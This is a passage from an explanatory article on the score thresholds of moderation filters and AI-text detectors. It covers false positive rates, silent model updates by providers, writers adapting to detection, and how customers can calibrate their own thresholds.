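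The false-positive rate also depends on what the rules allow. After Karr and colleagues had a language model improve the prose of the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 80% of them and GPTZero 49%. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), GPTZero flagged 65% of human-written texts and Pangram 43% after extremely minor edits by a small model. These flags are correct under a complete ban on AI, such as the one at the master's programme, but they are false positives under a rule that permits polishing. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) concludes that conferences with such a rule would penalise too many reviewers who had followed it.

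### A new model behind the same interface

A provider can replace the model that produces the scores without changing anything in the customer's software. OpenAI says in its guide that it plans to keep upgrading its filter, so policies that use the scores "may need recalibration over time". According to OpenAI's *Moderations*, a customer can request either the "latest" model or a dated version. Requesting a dated version should prevent unexpected changes for as long as OpenAI offers it. Amazon, Microsoft and Jigsaw did not disclose the dates of their models when Hartmann and colleagues tested them.

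Switching to a better model can increase false positives if the threshold stays the same. Suppose a filter scores 70% of harmful posts and 100 of 10,000 harmless posts above 0.8. Its replacement scores 95% of the harmful posts and 300 of the harmless ones above 0.8, and 85% of the harmful posts and 100 of the harmless ones above 0.9. With the threshold raised to 0.9, the new model would catch more harmful posts than the old one did, with the same number of false positives. But a platform that kept the threshold at 0.8 would delete three times as many harmless posts as before.

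The makers of AI-text detectors, too, can update them without notice, so Epoch AI recorded the version of each detector it tested. A provider can also change which scores customers see. Since July 2024, Turnitin has shown an asterisk in place of any score below 20%, according to University of Melbourne's *Turnitin*. The change hides the scores most likely to be misleading, but a university that had been reviewing papers above 10% could no longer use that threshold.

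Customers can easily detect when a provider has replaced its model by keeping a few hundred labelled texts and resubmitting them regularly. If the scores change, the model or its settings probably have too. Because the texts stay the same, this check can't detect changes in how people write.

### When writers adapt

People adapt to a filter or detector once it affects them. Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays, 200 of them AI-written, and its detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It makes 180 correct flags and 8 wrong ones. If three quarters of the AI users learn to avoid detection, the correct flags fall to 45 while the wrong ones stay at 8. The share of flags that are wrong rises from 4% to 15%, although the false positive rate hasn't changed. If the university measures AI use only by counting flags, it will think AI use has fallen by more than two thirds.

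Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of the AI-written abstracts that had been deliberately disguised. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram still caught most disguised text, but they tested a different disguise and an earlier version of the detector. They expected such results to change and recommended regular public audits so that customers could reset their thresholds.

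Honest writers also adapt. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which people whose posts were wrongly removed began to censor themselves or left the platform. The filter's measured false positive rate could then fall because these people no longer write such posts, even though the filter would still wrongly remove them.

### What an adjustable threshold offers

Providers can reasonably reply that scores let customers deal with many of these problems. If a filter returns only yes or no, a platform can measure how often it is wrong but can't adjust it. With scores, the platform can label a sample of its own posts, decide how many false positives it will accept, and find the threshold that meets that limit. It can also delete posts above one threshold and send those above a lower one to a moderator. Moderation API, a filtering company, lets customers see how new settings would score live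 traffic and compare the results with their moderators' decisions before the settings take effect.

Jabarian and Imas recommend choosing the acceptable false positive rate first. When they set the limit at 0.5%, only Pangram met it without losing much of its ability to detect AI text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes a smaller local check, in which the researchers chose a threshold of 0.9 after looking at how Pangram and GPTZero scored 150 human and 180 AI texts from their own study.

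To show with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 0.5%, a university would need to test about 600 human-written texts and get no false flags. Essays that students write under supervision would be a good source because they are recent and certain to be human-written.

Changing the threshold may also make little difference. When Karr and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of recent abstracts that Pangram flagged fell only from 15.8% to 14.9%, because few scores lay between those values. This also makes it less alarming that Jabarian and Imas found Pangram's best threshold to be 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. If most scores are close to 0 or 1, a wide range of thresholds may work about equally well.

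A customer's own threshold is also more vulnerable to model updates than the provider's yes-or-no flag. When a provider replaces a model, it can adjust the threshold behind its flag to keep the error rate steady, but not the thresholds that customers have written into their own software. Those customers need advance notice and time to test the new version.
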